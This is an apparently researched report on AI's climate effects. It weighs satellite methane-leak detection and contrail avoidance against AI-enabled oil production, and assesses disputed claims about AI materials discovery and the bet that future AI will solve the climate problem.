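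In a later trial, the French airline Amelia and the technology company Thales reported avoiding more than 2,000 tonnes of CO2e in 2025 by changing 59 of about 6,400 flights. In September 2026, *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific* (Armada and Vogler, 2026) reported that more than 80 Cathay Pacific flights had followed avoidance routes and cut contrail warming by an estimated 40%. Cathay Pacific and Google are now starting a larger second phase. Armada and Vogler mention no control group, so the 40% is weaker evidence than the results from American Airlines.

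The most ambitious project is Operation Blue Skies, a £5 million British programme that began in August 2026. It covers Shanwick, the eastern half of the North Atlantic corridor, which accounts for about 5% of the world's contrail warming. According to the Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI), tests will run on 20 to 40 days in each of the next two winters, when traffic is light. Air traffic controllers will coordinate the flight changes, so the project should not depend on individual dispatchers as the earlier trial did. Fortune's *Google and the UK think changing flights paths could cut down on climate change* (2026) reports altitude changes of up to 2,000 feet on hundreds of flights.

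Imperial College London and the University of Cambridge will verify the results. ATI calls this verification independent, but Sankar and colleagues list Imperial's Marc Stettler as a member of Contrails.org, which is helping to design Blue Skies. Publishing the flight and satellite data would let others check the work.

Verification will be harder if avoidance becomes routine. Contrails are only one or two pixels wide in the satellite images that Ghose Chowdhury studied, so detection software can miss them, and a missed contrail looks the same as an avoided one. In a randomised trial, the software misses contrails in both groups, so the comparison remains roughly fair. An airline that reroutes every suitable flight has no control group, and could claim credit for avoiding contrails that formed undetected or would never have formed anyway. Ghose Chowdhury warns that such over-reporting would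 turn avoidance into greenwashing. Airlines could guard against it by leaving a small random share of eligible flights on their ordinary routes.

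## AI in the oil and gas industry: finding methane leaks and raising output

Oil and gas companies use satellites and machine learning to find leaks of methane, the main component of natural gas. They also use AI to find oil and extract it more cheaply. The net-effect formula counts a leak repaired sooner as avoided emissions and an extra barrel burned as enabled emissions. The United Nations publishes records of the leaks, but oil companies rarely say how much production AI has added.

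### How satellites detect a leak

Methane absorbs certain wavelengths of shortwave infrared light. When a methane plume is in the path of sunlight reflected off the ground, less light at those wavelengths reaches a satellite. *Global Tracking and Quantification of Oil and Gas Methane Emissions* (2021) shows that images from Sentinel-2, which passes over the same place every two to ten days, can be used to find and measure large leaks.

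Wide-area satellites can find the biggest methane plumes but can't show which facility is responsible, so analysts combine their data with sharper images from other satellites. In January 2020, the European satellite Sentinel-5P detected a plume more than 200 km long that began near the Hassi Messaoud oil and gas field in Algeria. ESA's *A three tiered approach for methane detection* (2023) reports that Dutch researchers used a Sentinel-2 image to trace it to a single well, and that Sentinel-3 data showed the leak lasted six days.

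To estimate how fast methane is escaping, analysts add up the excess methane in the plume and divide by the time the wind needs to carry gas along it:

leak rate = excess methane × wind speed ÷ plume length

Suppose a plume 3 km long contains 1 tonne of excess methane and the wind blows at 3 metres per second. The gas takes 1,000 seconds to travel that far, so the leak emits 3.6 tonnes an hour. Any error in the wind speed causes a proportional error in this estimate, so if the wind was actually twice as fast, the leak emitted 7.2 tonnes an hour.

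### What machine learning adds

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which searches satellite images for large leaks and notifies governments and companies. The usual search method, called a matched filter, scores each pixel by how closely its light matches the pattern methane would produce. Some minerals and surface structures produce similar patterns, so the method raises many false alarms.

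*Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) describes the neural networks that MARS now uses to reduce this problem. The researchers trained the networks on plumes that analysts had outlined by hand. Each network takes an ordinary colour image and the matched filter's output, and marks the pixels that probably show methane. MARS combines the results of five networks, because a false alarm from one often doesn't appear in the others. The researchers tested this on 200 full satellite images containing 311 known plumes.

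| Method | Plumes found | Plumes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched filter with a fixed threshold | 225 | 86 | 79,273 |
| Five networks combined | 207 | 104 | 1,501 |

The networks found slightly fewer leaks than the old method, but they gave analysts about 8 false alarms to dismiss in each image instead of about 400. Roughly seven in eight of the networks' alerts were still false, so people have to check every one.

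In the first 11 months, the networks processed 25,024 images. Analysts confirmed 2,851 plumes and sent 834 notifications. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), AI flagged 80–85% of MARS's confirmed detections before an expert saw them, and analysts can now process 12 to 15 times more data. They don't necessarily find 12 to 15 times more leaks, since they would previously have started with the places most likely to have one. The models are small enough that their carbon footprint hardly matters.

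Connecting the networks to particular repairs is harder. Růžička and colleagues describe four leaks that operators fixed after MARS notifications, but the new system originally detected only one of them, at a Libyan oil field where wind had blown out a flare. For the leaks in Argentina, Oman and Azerbaijan, the researchers ran the system on archived images afterwards.

### From an alert to a repair

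After the software flags a plume, at least two analysts check it against the wind direction, cloud cover and earlier images of the site. They use maps and ownership records to identify the facility and its likely operator. The IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* puts the usual delay between the satellite's pass and the alert at one to seven days. The alert goes to a government contact, who should forward it to the operator. The operator has to find the cause and fix it, and MARS keeps monitoring the site to see whether the plume is gone.

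Most alerts get no further than the government's inbox. The latest figures come from different months of 2026, so they give only an approximate picture:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Plumes notified | More than 5,600, from over 1,500 sources |
| Alerts that receive a response | 13% |
| Sources whose operator or government explained the cause | More than 170 |
| Sources confirmed as fixed | 46 |

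*Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts of plumes and explanations. The response rate comes from a June announcement by UNEP (2026), which wants to raise it to 80% by 2030. EcoPortal's *El PNUMA anuncia en la COP31 el bloqueo de 46 grandes fuentes* (2026) reports the 46 fixes, in 13 countries, that UNEP announced at November's UN climate conference. They amount to about 3% of the sources notified.

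A response to an alert means only that someone investigated and sent information back. *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane 'super-emitters' since 2023* (Baker, 2026) reports that Mexico answered every alert in 2025. Yet the largest plume UNEP reported in August 2026 came from a Mexican offshore facility that releases about 165,000 tonnes of methane a year. Baker's *Canada plugs 'major source' of methane emissions from oil and gas field* reports that satellites have measured 122 plumes there since 2021. UNEP has received an answer about that site, but the methane is still escaping. The United States received alerts about 350 sources in 2025, more than any other country, and answered 2% of them.

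Neglect only partly explains the low number of repairs. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues write that, in the feedback so far, most plumes came from short releases that operators were permitted to make, such as during planned maintenance or emergency venting. These releases usually end before anyone can act on an alert, so the alert can at most help prevent the next one. Some repairs also need expensive equipment and take months or years.

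### One leak in tonnes

UNEP's *Satellite Data to Methane Action* describes one of the best-documented cases, in Algeria. In 2024 MARS analysts studied an oil well in the Hassi Messaoud field that was emitting about 27,500 tonnes of methane a year, or 3.1 tonnes an hour. Old satellite images showed that the well had been leaking since at least 2013, and probably since 1999. UNEP notified Algeria several times during 2024. It also raised the leak in person with officials and the national oil company, Sonatrach, at a training event in September, and the plume was gone on 14 October.

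The methane avoided depends on how long the leak would otherwise have continued:

avoided methane = leak rate × extra time the leak would have lasted

If the well would otherwise have leaked for another two years, the repair avoided 55,000 tonnes of methane. Over 100 years, a tonne of methane warms the planet about as much as 28 tonnes of CO2, so the saving is equivalent to 1.5 million tonnes of CO2. Over 20 years, the figures are 80 tonnes and 4.4 million tonnes. After the repair, the well could still have leaked up to about 0.5 tonnes an hour without the satellites detecting it, which would reduce the saving by up to 16%.

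The evidence that the intervention stopped the leak is unusually strong, because a well that had leaked for more than a decade was unlikely to stop on its own that autumn. AI's role is less clear, because the plume appeared in every good image of the site and an analyst who looked there would have seen it without AI. Earlier notifications had also failed to end the leak, so the September meeting may have mattered more than the detection.

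The result is very different for a short leak. In April 2026 a failed valve in Alberta released 175 tonnes of methane in a week before the operator repaired it in response to a MARS alert. If the company would otherwise have found the failure four weeks later, the alert prevented the release of another 700 tonnes.

UNEP's headline figures aren't based on this calculation. UNRIC compares the benefit of MARS to the annual emissions of almost 24 million petrol cars, based on sources that emitted 1.2 million tonnes of methane. But Baker explains that the sources had already released this methane since early 2023. Repairs only prevent later emissions, so the saving depends on how much the sources would have gone on to emit without them.

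It is better to start from the rate at which the leaks were emitting. UNEP reports that at least 19 leaks repaired after its alerts had together been releasing 1,200 tonnes of methane a day. Over a full year that would be 438,000 tonnes, or about 12 million tonnes of CO2e on the 100-year scale. This probably overstates the effect of the alerts, since some of the leaks would have stopped or been found anyway. For example, the largest of the six sources that stopped emitting between January and May 2026 was an Iraqi flare that went out of use when its operators sent the gas to a newer facility, and companies have reasons besides the alerts to build newer facilities.

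### What makes operators act

Companies lose income when gas leaks, but often not enough to persuade them to fix the leak. At an illustrative price of $5 per million British thermal units (a common unit for selling gas), the methane from the Hassi Messaoud well would be worth about $7 million a year. To sell it, the operator would need compressors and a pipeline with spare capacity. According to UN guidance, existing technology could prevent around 75% of methane emissions from oil and gas, often at low cost or a net saving.

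CATF's *Methane Abatement in Algeria's Oil and Gas Sector* (2026) estimates that a full set of measures in Algeria would save 935,000 tonnes of methane a year at a net cost of $116 million. That is $124 per tonne of methane, or about $4 per tonne of CO2e. This is very cheap for climate policy, but a company has little reason to pay for it if nobody requires it.

A fee can change that. In 2022 the US Congress approved a charge on excess methane from large oil and gas facilities, starting at $900 per tonne. At that rate, a leak the size of the Algerian one would cost almost $25 million a year, more than three times the value of the gas. Congress has since postponed the charge until 2034.

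Rules can also require companies to investigate leaks. Under the US Super Emitter Program, approved outside monitors could report a large leak to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the operator then had to investigate within days. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a proposal in October to abolish the programme. The agency argues that operators already get timely information from other sources. The 2% response rate to UN alerts shows that a voluntary alert system can't replace the programme's reporting duty, but it doesn't disprove the agency's argument, because operators may well repair some leaks without telling the UN.

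Customers can put pressure on exporters. CCSI's *Country Case Study* (2025) argues that Algeria needs to present itself as a lower-carbon supplier as the European Union moves to penalise high-carbon imports. The IEA and UNEP advise governments to name an official contact for MARS alerts and give that person legal power to demand answers. In countries with a contact, nearly a third of sources get a response, compared with 2% in other countries. Some of this gap is probably because governments that appoint a contact were already more willing to act.

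### How AI helps companies produce more oil

To find oil, companies send sound waves into the ground and record the echoes from layers of rock. Geologists traditionally spent months marking faults and possible reservoirs on images made from these echoes. A neural network trained on images they have marked can produce a first version in hours, so companies can examine more places and drill fewer dry wells.

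During drilling, sensors near the drill bit measure the surrounding rock. Models use these readings to keep a horizontal well inside a thin layer of oil-bearing rock, and to warn when the pipe may soon jam. This lowers the cost of each well, which can make previously unprofitable fields profitable.

Once a field is producing, engineers simulate how oil, water and gas move through the rock. A full simulation can take hours, but a neural network trained to imitate it gives an approximate answer almost at once, so engineers can compare thousands of plans for placing wells, injecting water or adjusting pumps. Better plans can raise the share of the oil they recover, which is often well under half.

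Some uses of AI to raise output produce oil that would otherwise have stayed underground, while others only bring production forward, so that a field yields more this decade and less in the next. An increase in daily output doesn't show which has happened.

### How much extra oil

The most specific public figure is from ExxonMobil, which announced in 2019 that Microsoft's cloud and machine-learning tools could support growth of up to 50,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2025 in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. This figure is a forecast, and it covers a whole package of data tools rather than AI alone.

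A barrel of crude oil contains about 5.8 million British thermal units of energy, with about 20.3 kg of carbon in each million. Each kilogram of carbon becomes 44/12 kg of CO2 when it burns:

5.8 × 20.3 × 44/12 ≈ 430 kg

The EPA's standard factor for burning oil is 0.43 tonnes of CO2 per barrel, which excludes emissions from extraction and refining. At that rate, 50,000 barrels a day would emit about 7.8 million tonnes of CO2 a year. The true figure for ExxonMobil's forecast would be somewhat lower, because "oil equivalent" includes natural gas, which emits less CO2 for the same energy.

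Holly and Will Alpine, who left Microsoft in January 2024 and founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign, have done most to publicise this issue. Stanford's *Holly Alpine* describes the campaign's aim as holding technology companies accountable for helping fossil fuel companies extract oil and gas more cheaply and efficiently. Holly Alpine, who had been one of the leaders of Microsoft's employee sustainability network, wrote in a resignation email that Drilled quotes that the company's work for oil producers was "negating all of our good work". Alpine (2024) made the case in *Fortune* that September.

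The Alpines had already sent Microsoft's leaders an eight-page memo in 2021. They later pointed out that none of the 50 oil and gas companies Microsoft was publicly working with claimed to use its technology to move away from fossil fuels. Some said the opposite, including ExxonMobil, which said it was using the technology to find oil more successfully. These statements are good evidence of what the customers want from the technology, but they don't show how many extra barrels of oil it produces.

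The campaign's numbers have weaker support. Brapodd, in notes to a podcast with the Alpines, lists the claims that AI cuts production costs by 10% and increases reserves by 5%. The IEA published similar figures in 2017, but for digital technology in general. Its 5% was a possible increase in technically recoverable resources, many of which may never be profitable to extract. The notes also call AI a major factor in the tripling of US oil production since 2007. Most of that growth came from horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, and much of it happened before oil companies used machine learning widely.

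Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the contracts by arguing that higher productivity would help oil companies move to clean energy. reddmonitor's *Microsoft won't save the planet* quotes him as adding that "it's not as if you can stop producing oil tomorrow". In 2022 Microsoft limited its specialised help with extraction to companies that had publicly committed to net-zero emissions. The Alpines object that such commitments can leave out the emissions from burning the oil a company sells, which make up most of the total.

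Google said in 2020 that it would no longer build custom AI to help companies extract oil and gas, though it kept selling them ordinary cloud services. Amazon said energy companies should have access to the same technology as everyone else. The Alpines want technology companies to limit their work on exploration and extraction, with exceptions for safety and for reducing methane, but are not asking them to drop oil customers altogether.

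### Would someone else have produced the oil?

The industry's usual reply is that if one company didn't produce the oil, another would. This is partly true. Extra supply lowers the world price slightly, and at a lower price other producers pump less, but drivers and businesses also burn more. How much of an extra barrel adds to world consumption depends on which group responds more strongly:

share of the extra barrel that adds to consumption = d ÷ (d + s)

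Here d and s are the percentages by which consumption rises and other producers cut their output when the price falls by 1%. If d is 0.3 and s is 0.2, the share is 0.6, so 10 extra barrels lead to 6 more barrels burned and 4 fewer pumped elsewhere. The reply would be completely right only if d were zero, meaning that cheaper oil didn't increase consumption.

In a 2014 study of the Keystone XL pipeline, Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated that each extra barrel of oil produced raises world consumption by 0.6 barrels. They and Georgia Piggot used a range of 0.2 to 0.6 in a 2018 study of Californian oil. The range is wide because economists disagree about how producers respond, especially over several years. If the large exporters in OPEC cut production to keep the price up, most of the extra oil could replace theirs, at least for a while.

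An American court has considered a strong version of the industry's argument. A federal agency had approved an offshore oil project in Alaska after calculating that emissions would be higher without it, because dirtier foreign oil would take its place. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected the analysis because it left out the effect of the oil price on foreign consumption.

Applying the range of 0.2 to 0.6 to ExxonMobil's forecast reduces the estimate from 7.8 million tonnes of CO2 a year to between 1.6 and 4.7 million. Even this assumes that the company would not have extracted the same oil using other software. A drilling tool should have to pass the same test of additionality as a methane alert.

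### Comparing the two effects

Nobody knows how much AI has increased oil production worldwide, but we can calculate how large an increase would cancel the benefit of the methane repairs. The calculation in the table assumes that AI deserves full credit for stopping the 19 repaired leaks, which released 438,000 tonnes of methane a year.

| Period for comparing methane with CO2 | Yearly saving (million tonnes of CO2e) | Extra oil that cancels it if 60% adds to consumption (barrels a day) | If 20% does (barrels a day) |
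|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 12 | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 20 years | 35 | 370,000 | 1,120,000 |

The world produces roughly 100 million barrels of oil a day. If methane's warming is measured over 100 years, AI would have to raise world oil output by only 0.1–0.4% to cancel the climate benefit of finding leaks. If it is measured over 20 years, the increase would have to be 0.4–1.1%. The increase ExxonMobil forecasts for one region would be more than a third of the lowest of these amounts. It seems quite likely that AI has already added more than 130,000 barrels a day across the industry, but it is not at all certain that it has added a million.

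The balance could change if operators fixed more leaks. According to the IEA guidance, satellites detected nearly 5 million tonnes of methane from very large oil and gas leaks in 2024. Stopping all of them would save about 140 million tonnes of CO2e a year on the 100-year scale, more than ten times the saving in the table. Private satellite firms and oil companies also use AI to look for leaks, as MARS does. But a company can use AI to find leaks without also using it to drill, so the benefit of the first use doesn't justify the second.

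Few public accounts include enabled emissions. Under the usual corporate reporting rules, the CO2 from burning ExxonMobil's oil belongs in ExxonMobil's inventory, as emissions from the use of its products, and in the inventory of whoever burns it. It doesn't appear in Microsoft's, even if Microsoft's software helped to find the oil. Google's total of 41 million tonnes for 2025 counts reductions by people who use its products but leaves out increases by customers whose emissions rose. Stern and colleagues left enabled emissions out of their forecast, and the IEA's Widespread Adoption Case also counts only savings. A model of the whole economy can include enabled emissions, but only if the modellers have an estimate of the extra oil, and the companies that could supply one have little reason to publish it.

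## New materials, and the argument that more capable AI will solve the problem

Cooling controls, contrail forecasts and leak detection get better results from existing equipment. Some AI industry leaders expect a much larger benefit from technology that nobody has invented yet. They argue that future AI will discover cheaper ways to make clean energy, and that this will cut emissions by far more than data centres emit in the meantime. Nobody can measure savings from future inventions, but the argument depends on several premises, and there is some evidence about each.

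### What Altman, Schmidt and Hassabis have said

In September 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published an essay called *The Intelligence Age*. Capital Brief quotes him as predicting that "astounding triumphs", including "fixing the climate", would "eventually become commonplace".

A month later, someone asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether the world could meet AI's energy needs without missing its environmental targets. He replied that the world would miss its climate goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it". TechSpot quotes him as adding, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

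In the podcast *The future of intelligence* (December 2025), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called nuclear fusion a "root node", meaning a problem whose solution would make many others easier. In February 2026 he predicted a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, with new materials for fusion or solar power (Fortune, 2026).

Of these statements, only Schmidt's directly weighs AI's benefits against its energy use. The case for the bet is stronger than his one-line remark suggests. A data centre emits only while it runs on fossil power, but factories all over the world can keep using a discovery indefinitely. If AI found a way to halve the cost of batteries, or to make steel cheaply without coal, the emissions avoided could be hundreds of times larger than those from the computing. Even a modest chance of such a discovery might then justify the computing's emissions.

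Temple (2024), writing in *MIT Technology Review*, objected that nobody could promise this, and that breakthroughs alone could not solve global warming. Schmidt has since conceded that "we don't know what AI will deliver", according to Fortune (2025). All three men also have financial or career interests in AI. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points to Schmidt's large stake in AI companies, and Altman has also invested in Helion, a fusion startup. These interests are a good reason to check the men's premises, but they don't make the premises false.

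### From a predicted crystal to a battery factory

The best-known attempt to find materials with AI is DeepMind's GNoME. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* describes how Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) used it to search for new crystals. Batteries, solar cells and computer chips all depend on crystals with particular properties.

GNoME's main method swapped some of the elements in known crystals for others, which produced more than a billion candidates. A neural network estimated the energy of each one. The most promising then went through density functional theory (DFT), a slower calculation that approximates the behaviour of the electrons. The researchers added the DFT results to the network's training data and repeated the process. Over six rounds, the share of the network's choices that DFT confirmed as stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%.

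A crystal counts as stable if it has no more energy than any mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms:

energy gap = energy of the crystal − energy of the best competing mixture

If the gap is zero or negative, the crystal has no tendency to break down into the mixture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crystal has an energy of −2.00 units per atom and the best mixture has −1.95. The gap is −0.05, so the crystal is stable. If somebody then finds another compound that makes a mixture with an energy of −2.03 possible, the gap becomes +0.03 and the crystal no longer counts as stable. This is why GNoME has two totals. It found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with everything in earlier databases, but only 381,000 were still stable when the new crystals were also compared with one another.

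A stable crystal may still be useless, so Merchant and colleagues filtered the list for materials that might let lithium ions move through them easily. They found 528 candidates for a solid electrolyte, the layer that separates the two electrodes in some advanced batteries. That was 25 times as many as an earlier search found.

The next step is to make the material. A chemist has to work out which ingredients to mix, how hot to heat them and for how long. MIT (2026) describes this as a slow process of trial and error, and its researchers have built a model that suggests recipes.

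Then the chemist measures how well the material conducts, builds it into a small battery cell, and charges and discharges the cell until it wears out. A thousand cycles of four hours each take five and a half months. If the cell fails, the chemist goes back to the recipe or to the list. If it works, a pilot plant has to make the material by the tonne, and an ingredient that was affordable by the gram may be too expensive, or moisture in the air may ruin each batch. Car companies also have to run their own tests and trust the new cell before anyone pays for a full-sized factory.

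These steps can take decades. A group led by John Goodenough at the University of Texas reported lithium iron phosphate, a cheap battery material without cobalt or nickel, in 1997. It reached nearly half of the world market for electric-car batteries only in 2024. Battery researchers knew about the compound for most of those 27 years, but they still had to make it conduct better and manufacture it cheaply.

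### The dispute over GNoME and the robot laboratory

DeepMind described GNoME's results as "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* contrasted that phrase with chemists' reactions. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined samples of the predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful at the same time.

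Their main objection is that DFT calculations of this kind ignore disorder. These calculations treat a crystal as if it were at absolute zero, with every atom in a fixed place. Chemists make real crystals in hot furnaces, where atoms of similar elements swap places at random. Zirconium and hafnium, for example, are almost identical chemically. A model that gives each its own position can predict a new crystal when the real product would be a slight variation on a known one. Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random from the database of stable crystals and found a known structure to match every one.

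They also counted 18,138 compounds containing radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities, and another 23,529 containing highly radioactive elements such as plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the database, and hardly any could be useful in a battery or solar panel.

DeepMind stood by "all claims" in its paper, Silicon Republic reported. Its best evidence is that other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. These matches show that the method can predict real compounds, but not that it led to any extra discoveries, because the scientists made the crystals without GNoME's help. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves welcomed a longer list of compounds, because most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring compounds that were already on record.

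On the day the GNoME paper appeared, researchers at Berkeley, with two of GNoME's creators as coauthors, reported results from A-Lab, an automated laboratory. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. Robots mix and heat powders, then fire X-rays at the product. The X-rays scatter in a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compares this with the pattern expected from the target compound, and changes the recipe if they don't match. The researchers reported that in 17 days A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds, all of them supposedly new.

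Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of the products were new. In their view, the software had usually mistaken known compounds, or mixtures of them, for its targets. About two thirds of the products were probably known materials with disordered atoms. In 2025 *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* described an automatic search of a database of known crystals. The search took seconds to find close matches for all 43 products, including two that had needed human help.

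In a December 2023 reply quoted by Chemistry World, Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, said that a human could certainly analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In the formal *Author Correction*, which Helix (2026) dates to January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily to science. They also rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. They have therefore conceded on novelty, but they still disagree with their critics about what most of the samples contained.

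The same problem has since come up with Microsoft's MatterGen, a model that generates crystals from scratch. One of its showcase compounds turned out to match one reported in 1972. But a known compound that made batteries cheaper would do more for the climate than 381,000 new ones with no practical use. "We just need one really good material," the MIT physicist Mingda Li says in MIT's *New tool makes generative AI models more likely to create breakthrough materials*.

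### How far the newer results have got

Battery materials are closest to the market. SES AI, an American battery company, says in *Introducing Six AI-Discovered Material Breakthroughs Across Multiple Applications* that six electrolytes found with its software are ready for mass production, including one meant to make electric-car cells last longer. In October 2025 the company signed a preliminary agreement with a Texas manufacturer, Hisun, for a joint venture to supply them. These are the company's own claims, and the electrolytes are still some way from being used in millions of cars.

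That last stage can be slow. After 12 years of work, SES AI's separate lithium-metal battery was only "nearly ready" for large-volume production, according to LeVine, in *In a ‘Come to Jesus’ Moment, SES Bows Out of Sole Manufacturing*. A new liquid electrolyte should be easier to bring into production, because a factory can often pour it into cells of an existing design, but it is also likely to bring a smaller improvement than a new kind of battery.

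In carbon capture, the startup Orbital Materials used AI to design a sponge-like material that takes CO2 out of the air. Waste heat from a data centre would help run the process. Semafor reported plans for a pilot at a British data centre, and Orbital Materials' *The Future of Data Center Technology* gave the end of 2025 as the expected date. By May 2026 the company had changed its name to Orbital Industries and was focusing on other work. *Orbital Industries, startup using AI to discover exotic new materials* (Kahn, 2026) describes its first two products as a cooling fluid for AI chips and a prefabricated data centre, and doesn't mention carbon capture.

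Orbital's cooling fluid shows how quickly AI-designed chemistry can now move. The company's model screened hundreds of thousands of candidates, and Orbital has since made a family of the molecules, found a manufacturer and begun tests with chipmakers. It plans to ship the fluid in 2027. Its chief executive, Jonathan Godwin, says that this kind of development would normally take ten years and $100 million, and that Orbital did it in months for far less. The fluid avoids a class of long-lasting pollutants, but its customers are data centres, so at best it reduces AI's own footprint. Companies that sell carbon removal have few customers as rich and as hurried as chipmakers.

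Work on catalysts is at a much earlier stage. Better catalysts could turn captured carbon into fuel with less energy. AZoCleantech's *Better AI Catalyst Data Speeds Up Carbon to Fuel Shift* (August 2026) reported that four laboratories were working together to make their measurements reproducible so that an AI model could learn from them. This work comes before the first step of the pipeline, because a model trained on inconsistent measurements will make poor predictions.

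In fusion, AI has mostly helped to control experiments. A fusion reactor has to hold gas at more than 100 million degrees inside a magnetic field, and the gas constantly shifts. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss researchers showed that a controller trained by reinforcement learning could adjust the magnets of a research reactor in Lausanne and hold the gas in chosen shapes. That solves one of many problems, and no fusion reactor supplies a power grid yet. A commercial reactor would also need walls that survive years of bombardment and a way to make its own fuel.

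### Whether discovery is what holds decarbonisation back

The argument's first premise, that the world lacks the necessary technology, is partly true. In its 2023 roadmap to net-zero emissions, the IEA estimated that technologies not yet on the market would have to provide about 35% of the emissions cuts needed by 2050, down from almost half in its estimate two years earlier. These technologies matter most for steel, cement, shipping and aviation.

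The other 65% would come from things people can already buy, such as solar panels, wind turbines, electric cars and heat pumps. Most of the technologies in the 35% exist as prototypes, and they need a full-scale plant and a customer willing to pay extra for the first few years of output. Temple's objection is therefore strong.

New materials could help a great deal even where they aren't necessary, because they can lower the price of clean products. Price is the reason many people don't buy the ones already on sale. If the clean option is cheaper, a government that can't pass a carbon tax may not need one. In some countries, cheap solar panels have probably done more for the climate than any treaty.

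### Whether AI can speed it up enough

Scepticism about AI's abilities has become harder to justify, and it would be rash to assume that AI will stay worse than a good chemist at choosing experiments. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how waves focus that had been open since 1991, and AI solved several other famous problems that autumn. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

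Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI because a computer can check a proof without a physical experiment, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn which ones worked. A battery cell still has to be tested physically, through a thousand charge cycles. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI also needs chemical insight, because materials data are scarce and synthesis is complicated.

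Several companies hope to fix the shortage of data by having robots run the experiments. One is Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million and whose co-founder Ekin Dogus Cubuk helped create GNOME. Latitude Media reports that Cubuk was more cautious in 2024 but now sees a clearer path. According to an article quoted by MIT News, Lila Sciences and similar companies could cut discovery time "from decades to a few years or less" if they succeed.

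Faster discovery shortens only part of the time it takes to bring a new material into large-scale production. Suppose a hypothetical battery material takes 5 years to discover and 15 more to test, pilot and manufacture at scale. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 20 years to 15.5. If AI also halves the time for every later step, the total falls to 8 years. The argument that more capable AI will solve the problem therefore depends on AI speeding up testing and manufacturing as well as discovery.

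### Whether deployment would follow in time

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. They then ask how to make trials faster and more efficient without waiting for AI to remove the obstacles.

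Energy has similar obstacles. A power line needs permits from every district it crosses, and a steel company that has just rebuilt a blast furnace will want to use it for another 15 or 20 years. The owner of a paid-off coal plant compares the cost of a new technology with the cost of coal alone. Like the alternative proteins in Stern and colleagues' forecast, new energy technologies also need factories and willing buyers.

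More capable AI could remove some of these obstacles by drafting permit applications, designing plants and eventually running robots that build them. Products that are cheap and come in small units can also be deployed quickly. The world installed roughly five times as much solar capacity in 2024 as in 2018. But the silicon solar cell dates from 1954, and it took decades of subsidies and factory experience to make it cheap. Fusion plants are large and complicated, so they are unlikely to spread as quickly.

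### What waiting costs

The last premise is that emissions in the meantime will be smaller than the eventual savings. Testing it requires knowing how much warming emissions cause. Much of the CO2 people emit stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends roughly on the total ever emitted. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated that each trillion tonnes of CO2 adds about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

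The world now emits about 42 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, including from deforestation. If it starts cutting emissions ten years later than it could have, and then cuts them at the same speed, the extra warming is

42 billion tonnes × 10 years × 0.45°C ÷ 1,000 billion tonnes ≈ 0.19°C

This result does not depend on how quickly emissions are cut later, because the delay adds ten more years of emissions at the current rate. The table compares delays of different lengths with the IEA's projection of data-centre emissions in 2035, about 0.35 billion tonnes a year.

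| Source of extra CO2 | Billion tonnes | Extra warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres for ten years at the 2035 rate | 3.5 | 0.0016 |
| One month's delay in cutting emissions | 3.5 | 0.0016 |
| One year's delay | 42 | 0.019 |
| Ten years' delay | 420 | 0.19 |

The first two rows are the best argument for Schmidt's bet. If AI brought the whole transition forward by one month, that would offset ten years of electricity emissions from every data centre in the world. The comparison leaves out emissions from hardware, the extra oil that AI helps to produce and any economic growth it causes. Including them might increase the required speed-up to several months or a year, which would still be easy to achieve if AI did even half of what Hassabis expects.

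By the same arithmetic, if governments put off other cuts by one month because they expect AI to solve the problem, the delay alone adds as much to emissions as the ten years of data centres. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI brings the transition forward by five years, and otherwise it makes no difference. On average, that saves one year of emissions, or 42 billion tonnes. A government that relied on this and postponed its own policies by two years would, on average, emit more than if it had not waited, and global emissions would be higher too if every government did the same.

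The golden era Hassabis predicts is 10 to 15 years away, and the new factories would come after that. If emissions stayed at today's level until that era began, they would add another 0.19 to 0.28°C of warming. Even if AI cut the cost of removing CO2 from the air to $100 a tonne, a small fraction of what most direct air capture costs now, removing the 420 billion tonnes emitted during a ten-year delay would cost $42 trillion.

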